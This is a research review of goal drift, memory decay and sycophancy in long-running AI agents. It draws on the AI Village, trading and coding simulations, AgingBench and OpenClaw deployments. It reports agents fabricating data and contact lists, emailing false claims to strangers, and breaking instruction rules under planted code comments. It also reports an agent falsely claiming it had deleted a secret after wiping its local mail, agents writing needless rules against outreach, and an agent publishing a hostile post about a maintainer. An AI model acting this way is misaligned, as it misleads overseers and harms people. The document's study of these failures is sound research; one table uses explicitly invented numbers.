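AI Digest, a charitable project that tracks what AI systems can do, started the AI Village in April 2025 and has run it on weekdays ever since, so researchers can use it to study how agents change over a year. Unlike the vending machines, the Village has no matching simulation. Other researchers have studied goal drift, an agent's departure from the goal in its instructions, in simulations that last a few dozen steps. These researchers didn't design their simulations to match the Village, but the Village's records could be used to check some of their claims.

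### Agents with computers and a group chat

Each agent in the Village has its own Linux computer with internet access, a Google account and a place in a shared group chat. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* (2026), the prompt before each action contains the agent's instructions, its memory file, recent events and the latest screenshot.

After every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to write down what to remember. The agent adds this note to its memory file and starts a new session that contains the file but not the full history. When the file gets too long, the agent rewrites it. The file is kept whenever the goal changes, so drift that lasts for weeks has to persist through the file, the chat or the documents the agent has left on its computer.

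The organisers usually announce new goals, such as selling merchandise or reducing global poverty, on Mondays. New models join as companies release them, and most stay. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day. In August 2026 it had 27, and Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026) gives their working day as eight hours.

Anyone can watch the sessions online, and researchers can request AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* (2026). It contains about 1.14 million computer actions, 165,000 memory entries and 123,000 chat messages, and points to screenshots of what the agents saw. AI Digest has not published the scaffold's code or the exact prompts, but it provides a dated log of changes to both and urges researchers to read the log before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time.

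That advice matters because several of the changes could look like drift. Gemini agents now have extra instructions on how to click accurately, idle agents get automatic reminders, and agents need approval before they contact strangers. The date when the chat closed to human viewers is also uncertain. Binksmith says viewers could write in it from April to August 2025, but according to the organisers' review of that year, the agents worked without humans from July.

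### Counted findings and anecdotes

In February 2026, AI Village published that review, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*. Its best-known case of an agent leaving its goal is OpenAI's o3, which regularly abandoned assignments to work on spreadsheets. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* (2025) mentions one with 856 rows. While the Village was planning an event, o3 also invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents believed the list existed, and each spent more than eight hours looking for it, about four of the Village's working days at the time. The organisers eventually removed o3.

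For two weeks, Gemini 2.5 Pro was convinced that a faulty system had trapped it, and it published a plea for help. It was only misclicking. The staff repaired its computer and talked with it until it recovered. In 2026 the belief returned, stronger. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* (2026) reports that the agent wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" about an intelligent adversary in its system. On 22 June the organisers made helping Gemini the whole Village's goal. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that the other agents persuaded it to run network tests, and that it withdrew its theory the same afternoon.

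Such beliefs also seemed to spread. In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (2026), Kozobarich and Horwitz report that the usually steady Claude agents came to accept Gemini's reports of bugs and stopped attempting tasks they could have done. They have no connection to AI Digest and call their essay far from rigorous. Kozobarich later described agents who spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When humans told them so, the agents thought they were being gaslit, and one agent's history of the Village recorded it as gaslighting.

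The organisers have some experimental evidence that choices spread through the chat. In a contest to win as many video games as possible, agents copied one another's choice of game. When the organisers repeated the contest without shared information, each agent stuck with the first game it found. The organisers give no numbers for the comparison.

| Observation | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Agents state an intention to fabricate, then do so | 64 cases in 109,000 summaries of their reasoning | count |
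| A newer model works faster | Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 chess matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eight | count, one agent of each model |
| Agents send false claims to strangers | about 300 attempted emails, most with invented claims | approximate count |
| o3 leaves its goals for spreadsheets | staff's observations over several months | anecdote |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro believes itself trapped | its own posts and the staff's account | anecdote |
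| False beliefs spread between agents | a few well-described episodes | anecdote |
| Later models stay on task longer | the organisers' judgement | anecdote |

The count of 64 is about six in every 10,000 summaries containing a stated intention to fabricate that the agent then carried out. It excludes false claims without a stated intention, such as o3's habit of filling gaps with plausible placeholder data and later forgetting that the data was fake. It also depends on how faithfully the summaries reflect the models' reasoning. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a smaller model writes Gemini's summaries and adds its own tone.

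Nobody has published the share of each agent's work that served the assigned goal from month to month, which is the measure most relevant to goal drift. Without it, the claim that later models behave better rests on conflicting impressions. The review says that Gemini 3 Pro persists through setbacks without distress, but Kozobarich and Horwitz describe the same agent as suspicious of its surroundings and inclined to treat its inbox as a war. In August 2026, AI Village wrote that many agents had drifted from their goals over time and that some hardly responded to the stated goal.

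That remark comes from a post comparing the Village with a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. The post argues that much of the incident would not have surprised anyone who watched the Village. However, its writers admit that they already knew the outcome when they picked the matching observations. They could probably have found precedents for a very different incident in the same way.

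The Village also has only one long-running copy of nearly every model. If Gemini 2.5 Pro distrusts its computer, the cause could be the model or the complaints that this copy has stored in its memory since April 2025. AI Digest ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 for four months, but it used a different scaffold and was meant to compare competence. The organisers could separate the two explanations for Gemini by running a fresh copy beside the old one and giving both the same goals.

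Memory certainly contributed in one later case. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on an outside forum were mostly talking to themselves, and listed the threads it wanted to avoid. When it next condensed its memory, it turned the list into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". The organisers could compare the two versions because the Village keeps old memory entries. Those entries are more useful for studying drift through memory than the agents' accounts of themselves are.

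### The same fundraiser a year later

In spring 2025, the Village's first agents raised about $2,000 for charity. The organisers set a fundraising goal again in 2026 with much more capable models, and *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that they raised $510. A forecast of no change would have been about four times the actual total, and a forecast that better agents would raise more would have been even further off.

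| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | about $2,000 | $510 |
| Human viewers in the chat | yes, often helping | no |
| Audience for the agents' promotion | mainly people | mostly other AI agents |
| Followers on Twitter | hundreds, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about ten, for GPT-5.4 |
| Novelty | high | lower, since many people now use agents at work |

Tekofsky's main explanation is that people were less excited. Most of the 2025 donors had been following the agents' progress, and in 2026 fewer people did. The agents produced more, including several websites and a promotional video, but much of their work never reached anyone who could donate. On one small blogging platform for AI agents, a Claude Opus agent wrote all but 190 of 187,460 comments.

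She does not conclude that the older models were better fundraisers. She argues that the first fundraiser run by AI agents can happen only once, and that the Village is closer to anthropology than to a laboratory experiment. The organisers had tried to keep the number of hours similar, but the models, the chat and the public's interest had all changed.

The rules probably changed the agents' behaviour too. Kozobarich describes a recent Village fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, apparently the same one, in which rules against contacting strangers made outreach difficult. The agents worried that nobody would trust an AI-run campaign and spent more effort on ways to verify the donations than on finding donors. An analyst who checked the log of rule changes would find a simpler possible explanation for this caution than months of accumulated memory.

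A second repeat had a similar result. In 2025 the agents drew 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. In June 2026, with a $1,000 budget and a professional organiser, they drew 15, although more than 70 had signed up. The 2026 attendance figure comes from AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), whose summary was written by a language model.

Donations and attendance depend on what people do, so they are poor measures of drift in agents. The agents spent the week before the fundraiser talking to AI agents outside the Village, and Tekofsky says they carried on in that spirit when the goal changed. A researcher could measure this carry-over directly by counting how much promotion the agents addressed to humans on each day of the new goal.

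### Thirty steps on a simulated trading desk

Laboratory researchers have studied similar carry-overs. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a stock-trading simulation that other researchers had built a year earlier. The agent manages a hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit. During the run, stakeholders send messages urging it to invest in low-emission companies instead.

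The drift score at each step is 0.5 − 0.5·(A − M)/T, where A is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M is the money in stocks that oppose it and T is the total budget. If the goal is profit, an agent with $80 in profitable stocks and $20 in green ones scores 0.2. An agent with $80 in profitable stocks and $20 in cash scores 0.1, although it has bought nothing that opposes its goal. Part of a score can therefore come from an agent's failure to understand that it had to invest everything. GPT-5-mini resisted drift consistently once the instructions made this requirement explicit.

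The team ran each experiment ten times. Over 30 steps, the older model GPT-4o-mini drifted, while all the newer ones showed little or no drift. The team then took one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had other models continue it for ten more steps, as if its history were their own. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, drifted further. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before they answer often named the right goal but failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently pursued the right goal.

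Menon and colleagues also changed the goal during a run, as the Village does every week. The agent had to reduce emissions for 16 or 32 steps, then switch to profit. When newer models continued from GPT-4o-mini's history in the 32-step version, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the green ones that GPT-4o-mini had bought. This drift looks more like a failure to undo earlier purchases than a preference for the old goal.

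In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the original instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Village agents have an easier task because the organisers announce each new goal in the chat as well as changing the prompt.

The inheritance effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to sort a queue of patients by insurance status. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, nearly all the models returned to the assigned rule, and only Qwen3-235B kept drifting noticeably. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. They ran each emergency room experiment only five times. Because the result depends so much on the setting, it gives little guidance about the Village,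 where the agents have more tools and vaguer goals than in either simulation.

### Twelve coding tasks

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, an overlapping team (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent 12 programming tasks in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In half of the experiments, the code contained comments opposing the rule, ranging from a colleague's tip to a warning from the legal department. The team tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 on three pairs of values, with ten runs for each combination.

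The clearest increase in violations came from GPT-5 mini when its instructions told it to skip a security check and the comments asked for the check. It followed its instructions at first, but from the ninth task onwards it broke the rule in every run. In the same experiment, Haiku and Grok rarely or never broke the rule, except in one run where Grok broke it throughout. Across all the experiments, more steps increased violations much less consistently than the comments did.

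GPT-5 mini and Haiku abandoned rules that went against security or privacy far more readily than rules that protected them. Grok, by contrast, gave up a privacy rule under pressure and sent out personal data. An operator might welcome drift toward security or privacy, but someone who can edit the code could use the same weakness to override legitimate instructions. Saebo and colleagues also note that some violations without any pressure may have been mistakes, since a language model that looked for deliberate violations found none.

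### Rath's simulated businesses

The largest numbers come from Rath, who simulated all 847 workflows. The ground truth came from the simulation parameters, the expert labels were synthetic, and the results table lists the losses as projections, including a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%.

He reports that 53.2% of simulated financial-analysis systems drifted within 500 interactions, compared with 39.7% for compliance monitoring and 31.8% for business automation. These percentages are hard to interpret because half of his workflows had no more than 127 interactions. He also classifies 342 drift cases in which the stability index stayed below 0.70 for more than 100 interactions. With the first 20 interactions as the baseline, a workflow needed more than 120 to qualify. If all 342 cases came from the 847 workflows, roughly four out of five of those long enough to qualify must have drifted,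 a much higher rate than the percentages he reports.

The paper does not explain how the simulation changed the agents' behaviour from one interaction to the next. If the program contained a rate of decline, the accelerating curve is an assumption rather than a finding, and a real deployment would test that assumption.

### Laboratory findings the Village could test

Researchers could use the Village's data to test whether drift grows with the number of steps. They would grade a sample of sessions on whether each served the current goal, then plot the share that did not against the number of sessions since the goal began. Gemini 2.5 Pro takes about 176 computer actions an hour, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. If each action counts as an interaction, it would pass Rath's median of 73 interactions after about 25 minutes, so the Village's data covers far more than the critical period.

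The agents' goals can make drift hard to measure. In November 2025, the agents had to "start a Substack and join the blogosphere". Ten of them started blogs, which is easy to check, but *The Best Lack All Conviction* (2025) found their efforts to join the blogosphere spottier, and there is no agreed test for having joined it. The organisers also observe that agents become less effective once they have done the obvious tasks, so a rise in off-goal work late in the week might mean only that the agents had run out of ideas.

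There is less evidence on asymmetric drift. In summer 2026, the GPT-5.6 agents limited their contact with others more strictly than their instructions required. One filled its memory with rules against bothering anyone while its goal was to reach out to other AI agents. This behavior resembles that of the laboratory agents that broke a rule for the sake of caution. But the Village's own restrictions on outreach also encouraged caution, whereas in the coding experiment the pressure on the agents conflicted with their instructions.

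The claim that one agent's drift can enter another's context is the best one to test. The Village has several reported cases of this, and two of the models in Menon and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have also been Village agents. In the experiment, GPT-5.1 resisted the influence of an inherited history better than Sonnet 4.5 did. If that difference holds in the Village, Sonnet 4.5 should pick up Gemini 2.5 Pro's false beliefs about bugs more readily than GPT-5.1 does.

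### Following a false bug report

The check would start with the chat messages in which Gemini 2.5 Pro says that a website or tool is broken. For each message, a researcher would collect the other two agents' computer sessions from the two hours before and after it, with screenshots. A grader who doesn't know which sessions came first would find the misclicks and note whether the agent blamed the system for each. The grader would need the screenshots because agents misreport what happened, as AI Digest warns, and because some bugs are real.

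The researcher would measure the share of misclicks that an agent blames on the system. A rise after Gemini's message would not show that the message caused it, since a difficult website could frustrate all the agents at once. The Village often divides its agents between two chat rooms, so the researcher could compare weeks when an agent shares a room with Gemini to weeks when it works in the other room and normally doesn't see Gemini's messages. The agents can search the other room's history, but the dataset records those searches, so the researcher could leave out sessions that followed one.

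With invented numbers, the result might look like this.

| Share of misclicks blamed on the system | Before Gemini's message | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, same room | 6% | 18% | +12 points |
| Sonnet 4.5, other room | 6% | 9% | +3 points |
| GPT-5.1, same room | 5% | 8% | +3 points |
| GPT-5.1, other room | 5% | 8% | +3 points |

Reading Gemini's messages would then account for nine points of Sonnet 4.5's increase and none of GPT-5.1's, as the laboratory result suggests. If GPT-5.1 also rose by nine points more in Gemini's room, its resistance on the trading desk would not have carried over to the Village. With 100 misclicks behind each percentage, the standard error of Sonnet 4.5's nine-point effect would be about six points, so chance could easily explain it. With 400, the standard error would be about three points. More than 400 would be needed in practice, because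 misclicks within a session tend to be correlated.

Two weaknesses would remain. Both agents may already have complaints from earlier weeks in their memory, which would make the effect of a new message look smaller. The exposure is also milder than in the laboratory. There, a model receives another model's whole history as if it were its own, while a Village agent reads messages labeled with Gemini's name. An experiment closer to the laboratory setup would give fresh copies of both models a saved Village memory, once with Gemini's claims and once without. That would require the exact prompts, which AI Digest says it may release to vetted researchers.

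Nobody appears to have run this check. When AI Digest released the data in June 2026, Binksmith listed open questions such as how cooperativeness changes over time. Outside work has begun with individual agents. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page lists a guest post on Gemini 2.5 Pro as a case of "compounding misalignment" and a study of persuasion involving Gemini and DeepSeek-V3.2. AI Digest also offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for analysing the data, which might well cover a first attempt at the check.

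## Assistants with persistent memory

Agents in the AI Village influence one another and keep changing goals, so it is hard to isolate the effect of their memory files. A personal assistant is a simpler case because it usually serves one person for similar purposes month after month. If its behaviour shifts while its model and scaffold stay the same, persistent memory is the first explanation to check. Researchers have tested such memories with invented conversations and with about two weeks of real ones. For evidence from deployment, they could inspect the memory of the open-source assistant OpenClaw, which is stored in ordinary files on its owner's machine.

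### A working life in 50 sessions

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) presents AgingBench, a benchmark that compresses an assistant's working life into 50 to 200 generated sessions. A program plants facts about an invented user in everyday conversations. In session 1 of one timeline, the user asks about reserving a study room and mentions that their library membership number is 46912. Between sessions 14 and 196, the user mentions twelve other people's numbers, including an uncle's and a cousin's. At ten checkpoints, the team asks the assistant for the user's own number, and a program compares the reply with an answer key.

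The main experiments use timelines of 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens. Running 18 of these with one model and one memory system costs roughly $1 to $18 in model fees. A real user who talked to the assistant once a day would take seven weeks to produce one timeline.

AgingBench compresses the calendar and also packs as much competing material into 50 sessions as 200 would contain. A detail such as the user's coworking space changes about 24 times, or roughly once every two sessions, which is more often than most people would change it. The rate at which accuracy falls per session therefore results from the design and shouldn't be read as a forecast for a real assistant. AgingBench also freezes the current date in the prompts of Mem0, one of the ten memory systems it tests, so the results omit any effect that elapsed time has on Mem0 through that date.

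### Four ways for memory to fail

Zhu and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms and measure each one separately.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | the assistant drops a detail when it writes or shortens its notes | share of planted facts missing from memory at the end |
| Interference | similar entries crowd out a fact that is still in memory | fall in accuracy on the facts still in memory |
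| Revision | the user changes something and the assistant gives an old value | share of changed items answered with the wrong version |
| Maintenance | the operator replaces the model that writes the notes, and facts disappear | extra facts lost, compared with the same timeline without the replacement |

Three of the ten systems show how much the results depend on memory design. Naive RAG stores every exchange word for word and searches the store when the user asks something. A self-managed notebook lets the model add, rewrite and delete notes after each session. Consolidating keeps the latest session in full and summarizes everything older to about 2% of its original length. The table gives results for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and the much newer gpt-6-luna.

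| Memory system and model | Facts missing from memory | Fall in accuracy on stored facts | Changed items answered with the wrong version | Correct answers about facts, session 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG, gpt-4o-mini | 0% | 37 points | 57% | 58% |
| Naive RAG, gpt-6-luna | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 62% |
| Notebook, gpt-4o-mini | 76% | 17 points | 50% | 19% |
| Notebook, gpt-6-luna | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 87% |
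| Consolidating, gpt-4o-mini | 88% | 16 points | 19% | 7% |
| Consolidating, gpt-6-luna | 97% | 17 points | 4% | 2% |

The notebook works much better with the newer model because the model writes the notes itself. Naive RAG hardly improves, because its search determines what the model sees. The summary fails with both models because its length limit forces out details that never come up again. A compressed test of a model with one memory system is therefore weak evidence about the same model with another, and many deployed assistants use memory systems that their providers have not described in detail.

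Replacing the model in the middle of a timeline can also erase facts. When gpt-4o-mini took over a notebook from gpt-6-luna after session 30, by session 50 the notebook had lost 18 percentage points more of its stored facts than in a run without the change. When gpt-6-luna took over from gpt-4o-mini, the notebook lost 21 points fewer. Both effects varied widely between timelines. In a deployment record, the first swap would look like sudden memory loss.

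Individual facts can also disappear suddenly without any such event. In one timeline, the user said in session 4 that they were loyal to a certain skincare brand. At session 20, gpt-4o-mini's notebook still contained the brand, although it described the brand as a shop and the assistant had been naming a neighbour's favourite brand since session 12. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. In the same timeline, a summary written by gpt-6-luna kept the brand until session 30, but the line moved towards the end as the text grew and was lost when the word limit cut the text short. A test of 20 sessions would have found the brand in both memories.

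### Locating the fault

An assistant can answer wrongly because it never saved the fact, saved it but did not find it, or found it but misused it. To separate these cases, Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the assistant works normally. In the second, the researchers give it the relevant entries from its own memory. In the third, they give it the relevant passages from the original conversations. They always include the competing entries and never mark the right one.

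Suppose accuracy is 60% in the first condition, 85% in the second and 98% in the third. Then 25 points of the loss come from searching, 13 from writing and 2 from using the information. For assistants without a search step, the researchers skip the second condition and instead check whether the fact was in the memory text.

In one case from the benchmark, the user's budget app works with a bank called ZephyrBank, and a friend's app works with StarlingBank. Six of seven memory systems named the friend's bank instead of the user's. For three of them, including Naive RAG, the assistant answered correctly when the researchers gave it entries from its own memory. For the other three, including Mem0, it needed the original conversations to answer correctly. Mem0 had saved the name ZephyrBank but had not recorded which app it belonged to.

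The user would see the same mistake in all six cases, and so would a researcher with only the conversation logs. Finding the cause in a real deployment also requires a saved copy of the memory.

Zhu and colleagues used generated histories in AgingBench because the effect of a long history is hard to isolate in real ones. They have not compared the benchmark with logs from real assistants, and they describe a check against production data as an open problem. They do not claim that their timelines match how people use an assistant. The benchmark can show that a mechanism exists and which designs are prone to it, but how often each failure occurs in real use remains unknown.

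### Questions and tasks

Most of AgingBench's tests are direct questions, such as "Who is my current nutritionist?" Real users more often ask for something that depends on the answer, for instance an email to their nutritionist about next month's meal plan. When the researchers rewrote their questions as requests like this, accuracy fell across the memory systems and settings they tested. Accuracy was lower on these requests from the earliest sessions, and in most systems the gap grew as the history got longer.

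The wording of the requests explains only a little of the gap, since the assistant could handle them when it was given the relevant passages. With a searchable memory, the model has to work out what to look up, and a vague search easily returns the wrong person's details. When the whole memory is in the prompt, the model more often has the fact but misses it while writing the email. Most of the failed drafts looked complete, and only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing detail.

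Scores from direct questions are therefore best treated as a rough upper limit on how reliable the memory is in use. Other compressed tests that quiz an agent probably share the problem. In the trading simulation of Menon and colleagues, some models named the right goal but did not fully pursue it, so an experimenter who only asked for the goal would have found no drift. Real logs consist largely of requests, so a laboratory curve based on quizzes would lie above the field curve even if both memories decayed in the same way, and researchers could mistake part of that gap for drift.

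### Forgetting a limit and ignoring it

AgingBench measures whether an assistant has its facts right, while goal drift and sycophancy concern what an agent does with the facts it has. The two kinds of failure can look identical in a log. Suppose a user tells an assistant to spend at most $50 on each birthday present, and three months later it spends $80 on one. It may have lost the limit or used an older limit of $100, which would be memory errors, or it may have had the right limit in view and ignored it, which resembles a change in values.

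Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the second case "state drift" in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* The agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of something although the current version is in its context. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions from an existing memory test, along with all the passages it needed, it got 36 wrong. Two language models from different families, acting as judges, both attributed 16 of the 36 errors to state drift. That is probably an upper estimate, because human annotators chose this explanation less often than the models did.

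Fan and colleagues then built StateMemBench, a set of 234 invented scenarios in which rules, amounts and decisions change over many sessions. Its scoring separates wrong answers that give the outdated value from other mistakes. An AI system that keeps to an old budget would count as drifting on this benchmark, although its willingness to follow the user's budget has not changed.

There is little evidence connecting lost facts to changed values. AgingBench and StateMemBench check names, numbers and choices, and neither measures whether an agent's priorities shift as its memory fails. They support only an indirect connection, in which an assistant that loses or misreads an instruction will act as if it had stopped caring about it. The third condition in AgingBench suggests a way to tell forgetting from a change in values, which is to show the agent the $50 limit just before it buys the present.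 If it still spends $80, forgetting is not the reason. GPT-5 mini would fail such a test in the coding experiment by Saebo and colleagues, because the rule it broke was in its own instructions.

### Real and synthetic histories

An assistant's behaviour can also shift while its memory works as intended. OpenAI said that stored memories sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, but gave no figures. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides some and also compares real histories with synthetic ones, which makes it the closest thing here to a direct check on synthetic histories.

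Researchers asked 38 students at American colleges to use a study chatbot for two weeks for any text questions they would normally ask an AI system. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept everything in one continuous conversation. On average, a student asked 90 questions across ten different days, producing a history of about 34,000 tokens, a bit over a quarter of the length of an AgingBench timeline. The number of questions per student ranged from 14 to 277.

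The researchers then compared the personal advice that each of five models gave when it had no history, synthetic conversations that did not come from the participants, a participant's real conversations, or a memory profile of the participant. They took the method from an earlier study of posts to a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A language model judged whether each reply found any fault with the user, and a reply that found none counted as agreeing.

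The largest increases in agreement came from memory profiles in three of the five models, with rises of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout's agreement rose by 25% with real conversations, but the memory profile made no significant difference. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either.

Synthetic conversations raised agreement by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Llama, using them to predict the effect of real conversations would have given the right direction but an increase too low by a factor of about 1.7, which is still better than predicting no change. For Gemini, the increase with synthetic conversations was only a fifth of the increase with a memory profile. The profile is a condensed description rather than a set of full conversations, so the format of the history may explain much of the difference.

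The synthetic conversations mostly show what any long history does to a model, because they were not designed to imitate the participants. Simulated users with the participants' habits and opinions might have come closer to the real effect. The format of the history matters at least as much when designing a compressed test. Testing with raw conversations could seriously underestimate Gemini's sycophancy in a product that gives it a profile, and could overestimate Llama's.

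Invented histories can also misrepresent how users reveal their politics. In the political part of the study, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained political topics with and without the participant's history, and participants rated how well each explanation reflected their own views. The explanations moved towards a participant's views only when the model could infer those views from the history. The shift was 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, compared with cases where the model could not infer them. Participants said that GPT-4.1 Mini had understood their politics at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases and Claude in 45%. Real users reveal their politics unevenly and often by accident. Simulated users who announce their opinions would probably exaggerate the effect, and those who never mention politics would hide it.

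The study has gaps as a test of drift over time. It compares the end of the two weeks with an empty history, so we don't know whether agreement rose steadily, jumped after a few days or levelled off. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote all the replies in the histories, and the other models inherited them as their own, as in Menon and colleagues' trading experiment. The students also knew they were in a study, and the researchers chose the advice questions.

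The first gap looks easy to close. The team could cut off each student's history after three, seven and fourteen days and ask the same advice questions each time. Outsiders would need new data to do this, because the team promised to keep individual queries confidential.

### What OpenClaw leaves on disk

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that connects a language model to messaging apps, files and other programs on its owner's machine. It keeps its memory in plain text files. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and boundaries, another file holds long-term memories, and the agent writes daily notes in dated files. Its instructions tell it to read the two most recent daily files at the start of a session. According to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), the agent can modify all of its workspace files, including its own operating instructions.

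Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, worked out what an investigator could recover from such an agent. They installed a February 2026 version on a virtual machine, carried out a series of actions and compared disk images saved after each one.

| Record | What it holds | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation transcripts | messages, tool calls, changes of model, any reasoning the provider returns | files stay on disk, and deleting a session only renames them |
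| Daily notes | what the agent wrote down that day | one dated file per day, which the agent can edit |
| Personality file | traits, values and boundaries | the current version, and earlier ones only where a transcript captured them |
| Settings backups | earlier models, channels and permissions | several older copies with timestamps |
| Runtime logs | technical events and the tools available to the model | about 24 hours |

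The transcripts are the best of these records. The runtime logs are the easiest to lose, because OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old when logging starts or its settings change. The logs are also needed to detect tampering, since a tool call that appears in them but not in the transcript suggests that someone altered the transcript. After a day or so, that comparison is usually no longer possible.

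The records are weakest for the personality file, which matters most for drift. The transcript records edits the agent makes with its own file tools, including the new text, but not edits the owner makes in a text editor. An investigator can therefore reconstruct many of the agent's changes, but has to infer an outside edit from a mismatch between the last recorded version and the current one. A daily copy of the folder would close most of this gap with very little effort or storage.

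OpenClaw also does not permanently store the exact text the model received before each reply, so researchers can see roughly what the agent could have known on a given day, but they can't rerun a reply from its exact input. Because the files sit on private machines and contain passwords and personal messages, researchers can study them only if the owners agree to take part.

### One or two weeks of live use

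*Agents of Chaos* tested agents in conditions close to a deployment. Six OpenClaw agents, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6, ran around the clock for two weeks with their own virtual machines, email accounts and chat channels. Twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave in order to find weaknesses. The researchers did not try to estimate how often the agents failed, so the study gives no failure rates that a compressed experiment could reproduce.

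In one episode, an outsider asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash wiped its local email setup and reported the secret deleted, but its owner found the message still in the online mailbox. When the owner asked the next day for a summary of the previous day, Ash posted an account that included the line "Nuclear options work". Ash apparently still believed that the deletion had succeeded. Anyone who uses an agent's daily notes as evidence should check them against the tool calls in the transcripts.

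The study also shows that a count of sessions can leave out many of the prompts an agent receives. By default, OpenClaw prompts its agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. That is 48 prompts a day, or 2,400 over 50 days, even if the owner never writes. A simulation of 50 conversations contains none of them. These prompts probably mattered less in this study, because they were buggy and the agents rarely took the initiative. The researchers also upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February, during the study, so any comparison of the two weeks would mix the effects of the agents' history with those of the upgrade.

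Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran a more controlled field test with thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. The test lasted one week, with about 400 sessions per agent. Four agents differed from a default agent only in their personality file. Messages averaged nine words from the agent told to speak rarely and 261 from the agent told to explain things. The agent with a contrarian personality used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with 11 for the default agent.

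A personality file can therefore change an agent's behavior a great deal, and an agent allowed to rewrite its own file could plausibly drift a long way. But the team did not let its agents do this, so the experiment shows only the effects of different files. Its word counts are averages over the whole week, so they don't measure change within it.

### The Shambaugh incident

Wilson and colleagues withheld the permission because of an incident in February 2026. According to Willison (2026), it began when a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, closed the proposal, which was clearly AI-generated. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

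The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes an attack on Shambaugh that he says an AI agent wrote and published autonomously. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent was an OpenClaw instance on an isolated virtual machine and that the operator rotated between several models. The operator claims he neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication, and The Decoder adds that he apologised to Shambaugh.

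The rejected proposal and the hostile post are well established. The main evidence that nobody told the agent to write the post is the word of an anonymous person who has an obvious reason to say so.

Wilson and colleagues go further and cite the case as an example of an agent that edited its personality file and became hostile. Establishing that would require dated versions of the file from before and after the change, along with evidence of who made each edit. The transcripts on the operator's machine could supply that evidence if the agent used its own file tools. If the file was combative from the start, the agent was only following its instructions and did not drift.

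Even a confirmed edit would not prove that the new wording caused the post, because the operator was also changing models. Researchers could test this by giving copies of the agent the old and new versions of the file, running each version with every model the operator had used, and rejecting the agents' code many times. If only the copies with the new file attacked the maintainer, the edit would be the likely cause. If the result depended on the model, the change of models would be the better explanation.

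### Testing a real memory

None of these studies compares a compressed run with months of real use. AgingBench has no field data, and the studies with real people or live agents lasted one or two weeks. OpenClaw's files would make a longer comparison possible if owners saved a daily copy of the agent's folder.

If volunteers did this for three months, researchers could pick out facts that each owner mentioned once in the first week and never again. They could then load the saved memories from days 10, 30, 60 and 90 and give the agent tasks that depend on those facts. They could also generate an AgingBench timeline with the same number of sessions and the same rate of changes, since the program lets them adjust both, and see whether accuracy falls at the same points.

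One volunteer would not be enough, because an agent that remembers half of such facts could by chance score anywhere between about 30% and 70% on a sample of 20. Thirty volunteers would supply 600 facts and a far more precise estimate. It would still be less precise than an estimate from 600 independent facts, because facts from the same memory tend to disappear together, as the 86 deleted notes did.

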